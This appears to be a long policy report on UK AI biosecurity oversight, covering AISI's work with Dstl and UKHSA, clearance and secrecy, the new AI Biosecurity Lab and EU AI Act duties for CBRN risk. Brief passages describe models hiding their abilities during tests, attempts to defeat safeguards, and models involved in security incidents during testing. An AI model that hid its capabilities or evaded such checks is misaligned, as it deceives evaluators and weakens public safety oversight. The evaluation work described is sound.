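AISI's job advertisements for a virologist and for a specialist in biological models both list experience in or with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence, the health department or UKHSA as an advantage. Experience in universities, biotechnology companies and AI laboratories counts equally. The chemical and biological team already includes virologists, bacteriologists and what AISI calls "long-standing CB policy specialists". A New York Times article carried by The Indian Express in 2026 did not mention Dstl or UKHSA, but described the institute's staff as a mix of "weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers" drawn from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

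Recruits from Dstl or UKHSA bring AISI experience that would be hard to put in a briefing, such as a sense of which results to distrust. But their knowledge of their old agency's work starts to go out of date when they leave, and hiring them takes specialists away from agencies whose advice AISI needs.

Temporary moves would avoid some of these problems, because the scientist could return with a better understanding of AI. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, AISI advertised loans and secondments of 12 to 24 months, and its 2026 advertisements also mention secondments. In the civil service, a loan usually moves someone between government bodies and a secondment brings in someone from outside, so a scientist from Dstl or UKHSA would probably come on loan. The advertisements show that AISI can borrow staff, but there is no public evidence that it has borrowed any from these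 two agencies.

#### Commissioned work and joint bodies

AISI could also pay Dstl or UKHSA to write questions, mark answers or run experiments. The 2024 notice was for an outside supplier to help with biological tests, and AISI has since mentioned "external wet-lab collaborations" to check specialist models' predictions. Neither source names Dstl or UKHSA. Public bodies can often arrange work among themselves without a competitive tender, so the lack of a contract notice is only weak evidence that AISI has commissioned neither agency.

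The clearest institutional link between AISI and Dstl is outside biology. In November 2024 the British government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), with an initial £8.22 million, to study how AI affects national security. The Cabinet Office's *UK and its allies must stay one step ahead in new AI arms race* lists both Dstl and the AI Safety Institute as partners, along with GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency), the National Cyber Security Centre, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The launch focused on cyber defence, and UKHSA was not among the partners listed. LASR gives Dstl and AISI a reason to meet, but that contact may not extend to their biologists.

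AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, set up an advisory board of experts in AI research and national security in 2023. Cross-government committees on biological security, covered in the next section, also meet regularly. Neither is public evidence that AISI, Dstl and UKHSA have a joint body to review the biological results of model tests.

The government intends to connect Dstl, UKHSA and AISI more formally through the AI Biosecurity Lab. According to DSIT's *Deputy Director, AI Biosecurity Lab*, the project's leader will need to secure agreements across government on data sharing, security controls and the release of results, and must work with Dstl, UKHSA and their parent departments, among others. The post reports to AISI's leadership. If the three bodies already have agreements for testing models, those are evidently not enough for the new lab.

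#### Clearance and classified briefing

Staff need security clearance before they can see most of what Dstl knows about hostile weapons programmes. Security Check (SC) clearance allows regular access to SECRET material, and Developed Vetting (DV) to TOP SECRET material. AISI requires its new virologist and its specialist in biological models to obtain both. The programme manager needs SC clearance and may also need DV.

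AISI would have little reason to put biologists through its most demanding vetting if they worked only with published science, so the requirement suggests that they receive or produce classified information. Dstl is a likely source of any they receive. The requirement is not evidence of what they see or how often. The programme manager also had to work out access to classified computing, which suggests that in mid-2026 AISI could not yet do all the work it wanted on secure machines.

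Clearance rules could also stop information from reaching UKHSA. The health scientist best able to interpret a troubling result might not be cleared to read it. The government could solve this by clearing a small group at UKHSA, and may already have done so.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Test results are kept secret when they could help an attacker choose a model. Secrecy also protects Dstl's threat assessments, which might reveal what Britain knows about another country's weapons and how it found out, and UKHSA's data, which could show which diseases surveillance would miss. AI companies also have commercial reasons to want confidentiality, and since AISI depends on their voluntary cooperation, it could lose access to future models after a leak.

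Outsiders have to take much of this work on trust. AISI keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, The Indian Express reported. A university virologist cannot check whether AISI tested the right tasks or gave too much weight to a result. The public also cannot tell whether Dstl and UKHSA reviewed a finding, or whether they disagreed about it. Knowing about any disagreement would be especially useful because AISI's own experts and its automated grader have differed widely on whether a protocol would work.

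Clearance rules also reduce the number of people who can help. AISI may consider applicants of any nationality, but developed vetting (DV) typically requires about ten years' residence in the United Kingdom. That excludes many foreign scientists, some of whom may have worked on pathogens that few British laboratories handle.

Another drawback of the partnership is suspicion about its purpose. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, interpreted the Dstl link as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence and national security. It warned that such uses carry serious risks of their own. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology had described the purpose more narrowly, as assessing risks from frontier AI. The department's account fits AISI's published work better,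 but the concern is understandable because Dstl's job includes finding technology that the armed forces can use. Publishing the partnership's terms would make the concern easier to settle.

Some of the reasons for hiding test results do not apply to the partnership itself. The government named LASR's partners and disclosed its budget without publishing its research. Dstl's forensics consortium works on matters at least as sensitive, yet its last annual event brought together more than 150 people from government, universities and industry in six countries. They discussed lessons from the Salisbury poisonings and the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. AISI could disclose whether Dstl and UKHSA reviewed its biological findings, how many of their specialists took part and whether they agreed, while keeping the questions and answers secret.

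## Who decides and who acts in the British government

The British government has divided responsibility for biological security among its departments in some detail. It has not published a procedure for when AISI finds that an unreleased AI model gives dangerous help with biology. AISI could warn the developer and the rest of the government, but no British body has a specific power to stop the release.

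### Responsibilities under the strategy

The 2023 Biological Security Strategy sets 15 outcomes and gives each one a lead department or agency. DSIT, the science department at the time, led on "responsible innovation", which includes managing the risks of new biotechnology. The Counter-Proliferation and Arms Control Centre (CPACC), a cross-departmental unit, leads on preventing states and others from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons. UKHSA leads on surveillance and diagnostics, and the Ministry of Defence on microbial forensics. The Cabinet Office leads on data sharing, exercises and response plans, and coordinates the whole strategy.

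An AI model that helps someone misuse biology could belong to DSIT because it is a new technology, or to CPACC because it might lead to a weapon. The government has mostly treated it as a matter of innovation. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) describes a "standing capability" to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse. This is presumably AISI's testing, and it appears beside DSIT's work on safe innovation. The government's 2026 progress report puts AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report under the same outcome, along with a £45 million fund to build up the engineering biology industry. DSIT therefore had to promote the technology as well as limit its dangers. On CPACC's side, the 2026 report mentions AI only in connection with the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate export controls on materials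 for chemical and biological weapons.

DSIT's role in this arrangement became unclear when Andy Burnham's new government broke up the department in July 2026. The business department took on science and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST), but the Cabinet Office did not say who would take over responsible innovation. DBIST is the most likely to do so, especially as Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that AI regulation is also moving there. In that case, the Cabinet Office would test models through AISI, and DBIST would write any rules for them. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, could connect the two because he holds a post in both, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The article also reports AISI chair Ian Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise departments at random.

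### The coordinating committees

Directors general, who rank just below the head of a department, chair quarterly meetings to advance the strategy. Departments report on their progress twice a year, and the meetings also cover plans for risks that affect several departments. In the year to July 2027, the government also wants to use the meetings to check that departments are keeping up with rapid changes in technology.

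A subgroup of chief scientific advisers on chemical, biological and radiological security also meets quarterly to give expert advice and challenge policy as departments develop it. It would be a sensible place to settle a disagreement about AISI's biological results, for instance if Dstl thought a finding was serious and other scientists did not. But the 2026 progress report does not list the members of either group, so it is unclear whether AISI attends.

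Scientists outside government have a separate route to it through the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, formerly the Biological Security Leadership Council. Two of its members described it to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). Piers Millett, who runs an international biosecurity organisation, said that researchers worried about a colleague's questions could previously use an anonymous police tip line, but the threshold for using it was high. The council gave them a less formal way to raise such concerns. Sophie Rose of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, praised the strategy but wanted more specific milestones, such as a plan, due by mid to late 2024, showing where Britain meant to lead on responsible innovation.

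Quarterly meetings suit long-term policy better than decisions about a particular model. If a company gives AISI four weeks with a model before release, the chance that a quarterly meeting falls within those weeks is a little under one in three. Officials probably have a faster route for urgent findings, but the government has not described it. Disputes between departments could now go to an AI Cabinet Committee, which Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 and will chair.

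### A worked example

Suppose a company lets AISI test a new model four weeks before its planned release. AISI finds that the model gives correct advice at the points in laboratory work where beginners usually fail. AISI's virologists conclude that the same advice would also help someone work with a dangerous virus.

AISI would tell the company, since its documented practice is to share results with the companies whose models it tests. A confidential agreement between them probably determines how quickly AISI must do so and whether the company has to reply.

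AISI would also tell other parts of the government. National security bodies are known to receive its findings, but which of them would hear first about a biological finding can only be inferred. The Cabinet Office is an obvious candidate because it is AISI's new parent department, and Dstl because it is the agency best able to judge the danger of a weapon. AISI can also reach the prime minister. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that the institute briefed Burnham on the growing risks of AI and that he asked it to publish its letter. His public warning afterwards was mainly about humans losing control of AI, so the episode does not show that a biological finding would reach him the same way.

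The four departments that define the thresholds for harm from biological weapons would probably then decide how serious the finding was. The health department is not one of them. The four departments' general responsibility is documented, but it is an inference that they would apply those thresholds to a single unreleased model, or could do so within four weeks.

If AISI or a minister judged the finding serious, they could ask the company to strengthen the model's safeguards, restrict its biological functions to approved users, or delay the release. This step is partly documented. The government says it has worked with companies to address biological and chemical risks and to develop the companies' own thresholds. In November 2026, Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about AI risks. That AISI or a minister could ask a company to delay a model because of its biological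 capabilities is an inference.

The company would have good reasons to follow AISI's advice. Releasing a model against the advice of government scientists would badly damage its reputation if someone later misused the model, and the company might have promised not to release models above a certain level of danger. But it might refuse if it believed that AISI had overestimated the risk or that a competitor was about to release a similar model.

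If the company refused, nobody in Britain would have a specific legal power to make it comply. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the government has also rejected a "kill switch", the ability to turn off a model in an emergency. Ministers might try to use general emergency powers, but this is a doubtful inference because Parliament did not write those powers with AI models in mind. In any case, a British order would do little to stop an American company from releasing the model elsewhere.

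UKHSA has no documented role in the decision before a model's release. It could plausibly advise on how soon hospitals would notice an outbreak and what treatments they had, since AISI describes the agency as a partner. If the release went ahead, UKHSA could also look harder for the pathogen or check that existing tests would detect it. Both roles are inferred. The agency could prepare properly only if someone there had clearance to read the finding.

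UKHSA's documented role begins when people might be ill. It would lead on surveillance and diagnostics and share responsibility with the health department for developing vaccines and treatments. The Ministry of Defence would lead on forensics, the Foreign Office on the international response, and the environment department on decontamination.

The government practises far more publicly for outbreaks than for decisions about AI models. In the year to July 2026 it ran Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise, in which thousands of people responded to an invented virus. The Dstl-led forensics consortium plans a tabletop exercise about a deliberate release. According to the government's descriptions, neither exercise begins with the discovery of a dangerous capability in an AI model.

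### Voluntary access

AISI has no statutory power, so the company in the opening example did not have to let it test the model. The company could have offered access after the release, or for four days instead of four weeks. AISI cannot demand a company's internal test results or make a company delay a release until the institute finishes testing.

Prime Minister Burnham's announcement in November 2026 took the same approach. He "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Foreign governments can also affect access. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that AISI began testing the latest models in October after working with both the developers and the US government.

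Voluntary access has lasted partly because companies benefit from it. AISI can test for dangers that a company may lack the expertise or security clearance to assess. It is also better funded than its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But these benefits matter least to companies that do not want outsiders examining their models, and those companies may need testing most.

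### The July 2026 promise to consider a law

On 14 July 2026, in its last days, Keir Starmer's government said it would "scope options to legislate" to carry out recommendations in the Biological Security Strategy. The options were to include ways to reduce dual-use risks from "AI-enabled biological capabilities", which could be used for good or harm. The government listed this among its ambitions for the following 12 months and said it would act as soon as parliamentary time allowed. It did not promise to pass a law or to give AISI new powers. It also planned to decide whether its guidance on screening DNA orders should become law.

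Burnham's government announced the break-up of DSIT eight days later. By 30 November 2026 there was no public sign of a bill on AI-enabled biological capabilities or of a set of options. The 12 months run until July 2027, and officials may be working on the options in private, so it is not yet clear whether the promise will be kept.

Ministers have sent mixed signals about legislation. At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). On 12 October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government said it was examining stronger legal protections. But the only bill in Burnham's announcement of 30 November was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres. As the government described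 it, the bill does not require tests of a model's biological capabilities.

Narayan opposed a new bill partly because, he argued, copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this was an overstatement, because a developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks being sued but is not forbidden to train it. Even if Narayan were right, copyright law would do little about biological risk. Companies can train models abroad and offer them to people in Britain, and copyright law does not govern whether those models give dangerous advice about viruses.

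Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a private member's bill in September 2026 to ban "artificial superintelligence". According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines this as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the relevant human authorities. A model that helped a person make a virus would probably fall outside that definition, because the danger would come from the person's use of it. The bill would also monitor and restrict "precursors" to superintelligence, which might include some models that could help make a virus. As a private member's bill without government support, it has little chance of becoming law.

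Other proposals would affect AISI more directly. At an event in Parliament, researchers and lawmakers called for licensing of advanced AI and a statutory footing for the institute (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). Licensing would let the government set conditions that a company must meet before offering a model. A statutory footing could do much less, perhaps only defining AISI's duties and making the institute harder for ministers to abolish.

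### Arguments about statutory powers

The best argument for a law is that access to models should not depend on a company's goodwill or on relations with the US government. Parliament could require companies to submit their most capable models for testing before offering them in Britain. It could also require AISI to share serious biological findings with Dstl and UKHSA, which would give the health agency a defined role. A power to require changes would let the government act on a finding when persuasion failed.

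Opponents of a British law demanding access to models can point out that most leading developers are abroad. If the US government told a company not to share a model, the company could not obey both governments and might withhold the model from British customers. The law would do even less about models that anyone can download. Narayan (2026) argued in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that the spread of openly distributed models makes it impossible for a country to be "an isolated island". This is a good reason to want international rules as well, but British customers are valuable enough that a domestic law would still have some influence.

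A law could also make companies less open with AISI. They sometimes give it versions of their models with different safeguards from the public ones, which helps it find out what the models can do. If AISI could block a release, companies might have their lawyers check every exchange and hand over only what the law required. AISI's access might then be more reliable but give it less information. Parliament could limit that loss by giving decisions on penalties to a body that doesn't test the models.

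Deciding when to block a model would be harder. The evidence that AI helps novices is much stronger for written protocols than for laboratory work. A minister who acted on written tests alone might block a useful model that posed little extra danger, but a laboratory study could take months. The company could also challenge the decision in court, where the government would have to defend it with evidence it wanted to keep secret.

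Narayan made a different argument in his speech, that laws achieve little without expert institutions to enforce them. He cited the factory inspectors that Britain created in 1833, after earlier laws to protect child workers had failed. This example supports both sides, because the inspectors had legal powers as well as expertise. They could enter a mill without the owner's permission, whereas AISI needs the developer's permission to test a model.

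A duty to provide access is easier to justify than a power to block releases. It would burden a company relatively little if the tests found nothing, and the government would not have to prove that a model was dangerous before examining it. But it would not solve the problem in the worked example, where the company provided access and then refused to make changes. Parliament could decide on the duty and the power separately.

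Closer coordination would not necessarily require a law. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up a joint testing group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force. Its initial members came from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. They did not include the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the closest American equivalent of UKHSA. A British version could bring AISI, Dstl and UKHSA together to plan tests and review the results, though it would have no more power over companies than AISI has now. The American institute has since been reorganised as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press. It is unclear whether TRAINS still works in its original form.

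## The AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will bring biologists and AI specialists together to build defences against biological threats with the help of AI. The Cabinet Office says the lab will first work on detecting emerging threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. The government has not announced any powers for the lab over AI companies or asked it to test their models for danger.

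Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* gives the lab a wider purpose, listing ensuring that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon as one of its two main objectives. The Cabinet Office includes prevention in the lab's general mission, but a model's developer is mainly responsible for stopping it from giving dangerous help, and AISI tests the safeguards. The article also reports a warning from RAND, an American research organisation, that no single safeguard is enough. RAND recommends combining limits on access to AI, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. The lab's first two jobs would mostly improve the response to an attack, and they would be just as useful in a natural outbreak.

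### The money

The government is providing £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which includes the lab. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the breakdown below and announces a separate sum for AISI.

| Amount | Source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | Government | The AI Biosecurity Lab |
| £65 million | Government | Biological surveillance, and countermeasures for priority pathogens |
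| Up to £200 million, not in cash | OpenAI and Anthropic | Credits, model access and technical support for the lab |
| £120 million | Government | AISI's testing, research and technical standards; outside the initiative |

The Budget on 28 October confirmed the £165 million and the £120 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

The Cabinet Office's headline figure of "up to £300mn" for the lab combines the government's £100 million with the companies' contributions. Credits let the lab use the companies' models and computers for free, but the lab cannot use them to pay virologists or buy freezers. It will have to cover those costs from the £100 million or find other funders. The government hopes philanthropists will contribute.

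OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits. Anthropic has promised "up to" £100 million, which seems to include technical support as well as credits. The value of either promise depends on how much the lab can use. If the lab used £10 million of credits a year for five years and the rest then expired, it would receive £50 million, a quarter of the combined £200 million maximum. The Cabinet Office has not said whether the credits expire.

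The lab's yearly budget is also unclear, because HM Treasury does not say how many years the funding covers. It gives no period for AISI's funding either, though it specifies three years for the AI Economics Institute's £23 million. If the £100 million were spread over five years, it would come to £20 million a year. By comparison, the UK government is investing £1 billion in the Network of National Biosecurity Centres, whose work the lab is supposed to support.

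A July 2026 figure of £115 million for AI defences is hard to reconcile with these sums. The Treasury and Cabinet Office announcements of 24 October do not mention it, and no combination of the amounts in the table comes to £115 million. Britain changed government that month, so the October package might include the earlier money, replace it or add to it. Adding the £115 million to the £165 million could therefore count the same money twice.

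### Working with the health and defence agencies

The initiative links the lab and the life sciences industry with the network's three agencies: UKHSA, Dstl and the Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA). The government has not published a division of work, but the agencies' existing roles suggest one. UKHSA has wastewater and hospital data that could train an AI system to recognise normal levels of infection. APHA could add data on animals, in which many new human diseases begin. Dstl could advise on the signs of a deliberate release and test detection tools on organisms that few universities can handle safely.

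The Treasury has not named the recipients of the £65 million either. UKHSA is a likely one, given its existing responsibilities.

The lab will need the agencies' staff as well as their data. Suppose it builds software that reads genetic data from 10,000 patient samples a month, one of which contains a new threat. If the software catches the threat but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless samples, somebody has to check about 101 samples. Reducing the false alarms to 0.1% would cut that to about 11, but could make the software miss more real threats. UKHSA's laboratories would probably do the checking, so they should help decide how sensitive the software is.

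Countermeasures have a similar limit. AI may find a promising vaccine quickly, but people still have to test it and manufacture it in quantity. If design took 10 weeks of a 60-week process, instant design would save only a sixth of the time. The lab therefore also intends to speed up testing. Britain has recently gained some manufacturing capacity. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report July 2025 July 2026* records the opening of a Moderna plant at Harwell that makes mRNA vaccines.

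Any new vaccine or drug would also need approval from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The lab will work with the MHRA to prepare for health emergencies and to inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines. For example, they could agree before an outbreak what evidence the MHRA would require for an AI-designed vaccine, so that scientists could start collecting it at once. The MHRA would also need advice from outside the lab, since it may one day have to judge the lab's own products.

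### Access to restricted models

A scientist developing a treatment for a dangerous virus may ask an AI model much the same questions as someone who wants to misuse the virus, so safeguards against misuse can easily block the scientist too. Companies can avoid this through trusted access, which gives vetted users models or model functions that the public cannot use.

OpenAI will give the lab trusted access to its most capable relevant models through a programme called Rosalind Biodefense, and Anthropic has promised trusted access too. Google DeepMind's scientists will collaborate with the lab on research, but the company says only that it "will look to provide" trusted access to its Gemini and specialised scientific models. Basecamp Research, a London company that develops AI for biology, will share its models and expertise.

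This access would make the lab a target for theft. Someone who stole a researcher's login might get answers that the public version of a model refuses to give. The lab can reduce this risk by limiting who has access and recording what they ask, though strict controls would slow down its scientists.

The lab could also lose its access if the White House extended its reported request about British testers to cover biodefence researchers. Narayan, welcoming the lab, said that Britain could not afford "to rely entirely on technology built overseas", but the lab will depend heavily on American companies. Having several suppliers protects it if one company withdraws, but less so if the American government objects to all of them supplying it.

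### How the lab differs from AISI

AISI studies whether AI models could help people cause harm, while the lab will use models to build defences. The lab's scientists will use AI for real biological work every day, so they should find weaknesses that AISI's tests miss. AISI's results could show which kinds of misuse are becoming easier and help the lab decide which countermeasures to develop first.

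The Cabinet Office compares the lab to AISI as an employer of technical specialists but does not describe a working relationship between them. According to the earlier job advertisement, however, the deputy director leading the project reports to AISI's leadership. AISI may be setting up the lab before the lab becomes independent, or it may keep some control afterwards. If AISI helped to run the lab, it would have an interest in good relations with the lab's corporate supporters, whose models it also tests.

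The lab will have a scientific advisory committee with members from universities, industry, charities and other non-profits. The Cabinet Office did not name any members, a director or a site in October, and there was still no public sign of any in November. The Cabinet Office has also not said who will appoint the lab's board or whether companies that support the lab can sit on the committee.

In *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, Reid (2026) sees the lab as part of a British strategy to create AI institutions outside existing departments. Such institutions can often hire faster than departments and set their own research priorities. They may also be harder for Parliament to supervise, unless the government makes regular public reporting a condition of funding.

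#### Competition for staff

AISI and the lab will both want scientists who understand dangerous pathogens and can work with advanced AI. Few people have both skills, and AI companies want them too. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who co-wrote a 2026 paper on whether AI helps novices with computer-based biological tasks, joined OpenAI as a research programme manager in June, Hindustan Times reports.

AISI's extra £120 million could intensify this competition. The sum is roughly two years of the institute's spending, based on the Associated Press's figures. If both organisations spend their new money on recruiting from the same small group, salaries will rise before the number of specialists does. They may also recruit from UKHSA and Dstl, which the lab needs as partners.

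techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) is more optimistic. The technology industry's trade association argues that a specialised organisation will ensure that Britain has the technical talent it needs for AI biosecurity. The lab might attract people who would otherwise work abroad or in unrelated fields, and any project that used only unclassified data could employ foreign scientists who do not qualify for AISI's highest security clearance. But training a new virologist takes years. Until more specialists are available, joint appointments would make better use of the existing ones than competing for them.

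### Support from AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic sell products that may increase the risks the lab is supposed to reduce, so critics could reasonably suspect them of buying goodwill. A company that has given the lab £100 million in credits can mention the gift when asked whether its latest model is too dangerous, and ministers who have praised the gift may find it awkward to criticise the company. The announcement also came at a useful time for both companies. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* noted that their models had been involved in security incidents during testing, which had increased the pressure on governments to regulate.

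Anthropic's promised gift of £100 million (about $134 million) equals roughly 1% of its operating expenses last year, which were more than $12 billion according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. The credits may cost Anthropic less to provide than their stated price.

But the conflict of interest would be much worse if the companies were paying for AISI, which judges their models. The lab's findings will not determine whether a company may release a product. It is also fair to expect companies to help pay to reduce a risk they have helped create. If the lab refused their help, it would have to buy access to the same models with public money, and might not get the versions its scientists need.

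The government presents the lab as a way to influence a technology that will develop anyway. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reported that Narayan told the BBC the main political choice was between being "passive in the face of AI" and shaping it in the public interest. He rejected both leaving AI to other countries and letting "tech barons" do as they liked. Speaking for Anthropic, Matt Clifford, its head of international affairs and a former AI adviser to the prime minister, said that combining frontier AI with British science and government expertise would help detect threats earlier, speed up medical treatments and contribute to the safe use of AI across society. Clifford's move from government to Anthropic is another reason to publish the terms of the company's support, though it is not evidence of impropriety.

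A computer security incident that same week supports both sides. OpenAI's technology had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use, and 32 government services went offline while staff dealt with the problem. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre worked with OpenAI to contain the damage. The company's help was valuable partly because its technology had made the flaws easier to find.

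A software company can distribute a repair within days, but a new vaccine takes months at best. A developer therefore could not justify releasing a dangerous model by pointing to the lab's work on countermeasures, because the model might be in use long before the countermeasures were ready. The lab may eventually reduce the harm an attacker could do, but for now it is a poor substitute for safeguards on the models.

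The government could answer much of the objection by publishing its agreements with the companies. The most important terms cover whether a company can withdraw its credits after a disagreement, review research before publication, or use the lab's data to improve its own products. The lab could also design its software to work with models from different suppliers, so that it could keep working if it lost one.

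## What EU law requires of model providers on biological risk

The EU's AI Act requires the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls *providers*, to assess and reduce the models' risks, including the risk that someone uses a model to cause harm with a pathogen. The Act covers any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The provider runs the tests and first decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The Commission, through the AI Office, can check the provider's work, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules. In Britain, by contrast, companies choose whether to let AISI test their models.

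### Which models carry the extra duties

The heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. Under *Article 51*, a model falls into this category if benchmarks or other technical tools show that it has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

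The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or individual calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates this total as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) used in training. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Training one with 120 billion parameters on the same text would take about 1.1 × 10^25, just above it.

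The threshold does not measure biological ability. A model trained mostly on computer code could cross it, while one trained on a lot of virology could stay below it. The rules allow some correction, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and a provider above it can use evidence of what its model can do to contest the presumption of systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Specialist biological models fit the category less clearly, although Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) that including ESM3 would be desirable.

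A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. A company planning a very large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the model is finished.

### The duties in the Act

Article 55 of the Act requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models and their physical infrastructure secure (summarised by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, 2025).

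The four duties cover biological risk through the definition of systemic risk, although none of them mentions biology. That definition includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety and public security that can spread on a large scale. *Recital 110* names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, including the ways a model might lower "barriers to entry" for people seeking weapons. A recital explains the purpose of a law and helps courts interpret it, but creates no duty by itself. Even so, a provider would struggle to justify leaving biological weapons out of its assessment.

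### Following a model through the Code

The voluntary Code of Practice explains how to carry out an assessment, which the Act does not. The explanation is in the Code's chapter on safety and security, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*. Every signatory must examine four risks: CBRN, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code's definition of CBRN risk covers attacks and accidents. It includes models that make it much easier to attempt an attack and models that greatly increase the damage someone could do, so it applies to help for experts as well as novices.

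A provider must first write a *framework*, a standing document that explains how it will judge and respond to risks. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

#### Scenarios and tests

For each risk, the provider develops scenarios of how harm could happen. One biological scenario might involve a hostile group with little training, and another a careless scientist. Under the Code, the provider decides how many scenarios to develop and how detailed to make them. It then works out how events in each scenario could unfold and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a probability or a word such as "moderate".

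The provider must also test the model with methods that are at least state of the art. The Code's examples include question sets, longer tasks, attempts to defeat the safeguards, and human uplift studies. Another is "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which would let a provider test the model using a harmless substitute for something the provider may not lawfully handle. These are only examples, so a provider can meet the Code without an uplift study. But it must show that its results are a fair guide to what would happen outside the test, which is difficult with question sets alone because of the gap between novices' written and laboratory results.

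Testers must try to bring out a model's full abilities. They have to match the skill of the people in the misuse scenario and reduce the chance that the model hides its abilities. The Code lists fine-tuning as one technique for this, and says testers should have the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. AISI often cannot fine-tune the models it tests, so a company that follows the Code is likely to learn more about its own model than AISI can. Under the Code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods.

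#### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The provider compares the results with *risk tiers*, the capability levels defined in its framework. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. A provider may use other criteria for some risks if tiers are unsuitable, but not for CBRN risks.

A provider must also leave a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail. Suppose it sets a tier at a 50% increase in novices' success on a harmless laboratory task. Its study finds an increase of 40%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%. A provider with a sensible margin would act as if the model had reached the tier, because the true increase could be above 50%.

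The provider chooses the tiers, so it also decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET argues that fixing the criteria in advance stops a company from relaxing them when it wants to release a model. The protection is weaker than CSET suggests because the Code lets a provider update its framework, though the provider must record what it changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office.

If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must not go ahead. It must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections, and repeat the assessment. Protections might include removing some material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users ask, or limiting access to vetted users. They must withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them.

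The provider must also protect the model from theft, since a thief could try to remove the safeguards. It must at least plan for insiders and for outside criminals, whom the Code describes as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It must also plan for any more capable thieves it expects, such as a foreign intelligence service.

A provider can skip parts of this process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and must not create materially different risk scenarios. The earlier model may have been on the market already when the Code appeared in July 2025, even if it never went through the Code's full process. This saves work on small updates, but it makes the choice of biological benchmarks important, because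 two models with the same top score on a benchmark that is too easy may differ greatly in how much they help with laboratory work.

### What the AI Office receives

The provider sends its main evidence to the AI Office in a *Model Report*. It must justify its decision that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report includes all the relevant test results, comparisons with human scores where they exist, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An AI Office biologist could read those examples to see whether the model gave expert advice or whether a lenient grader passed vague answers. Five examples are too few to estimate how often either happened, but the AI Office can ask for more.

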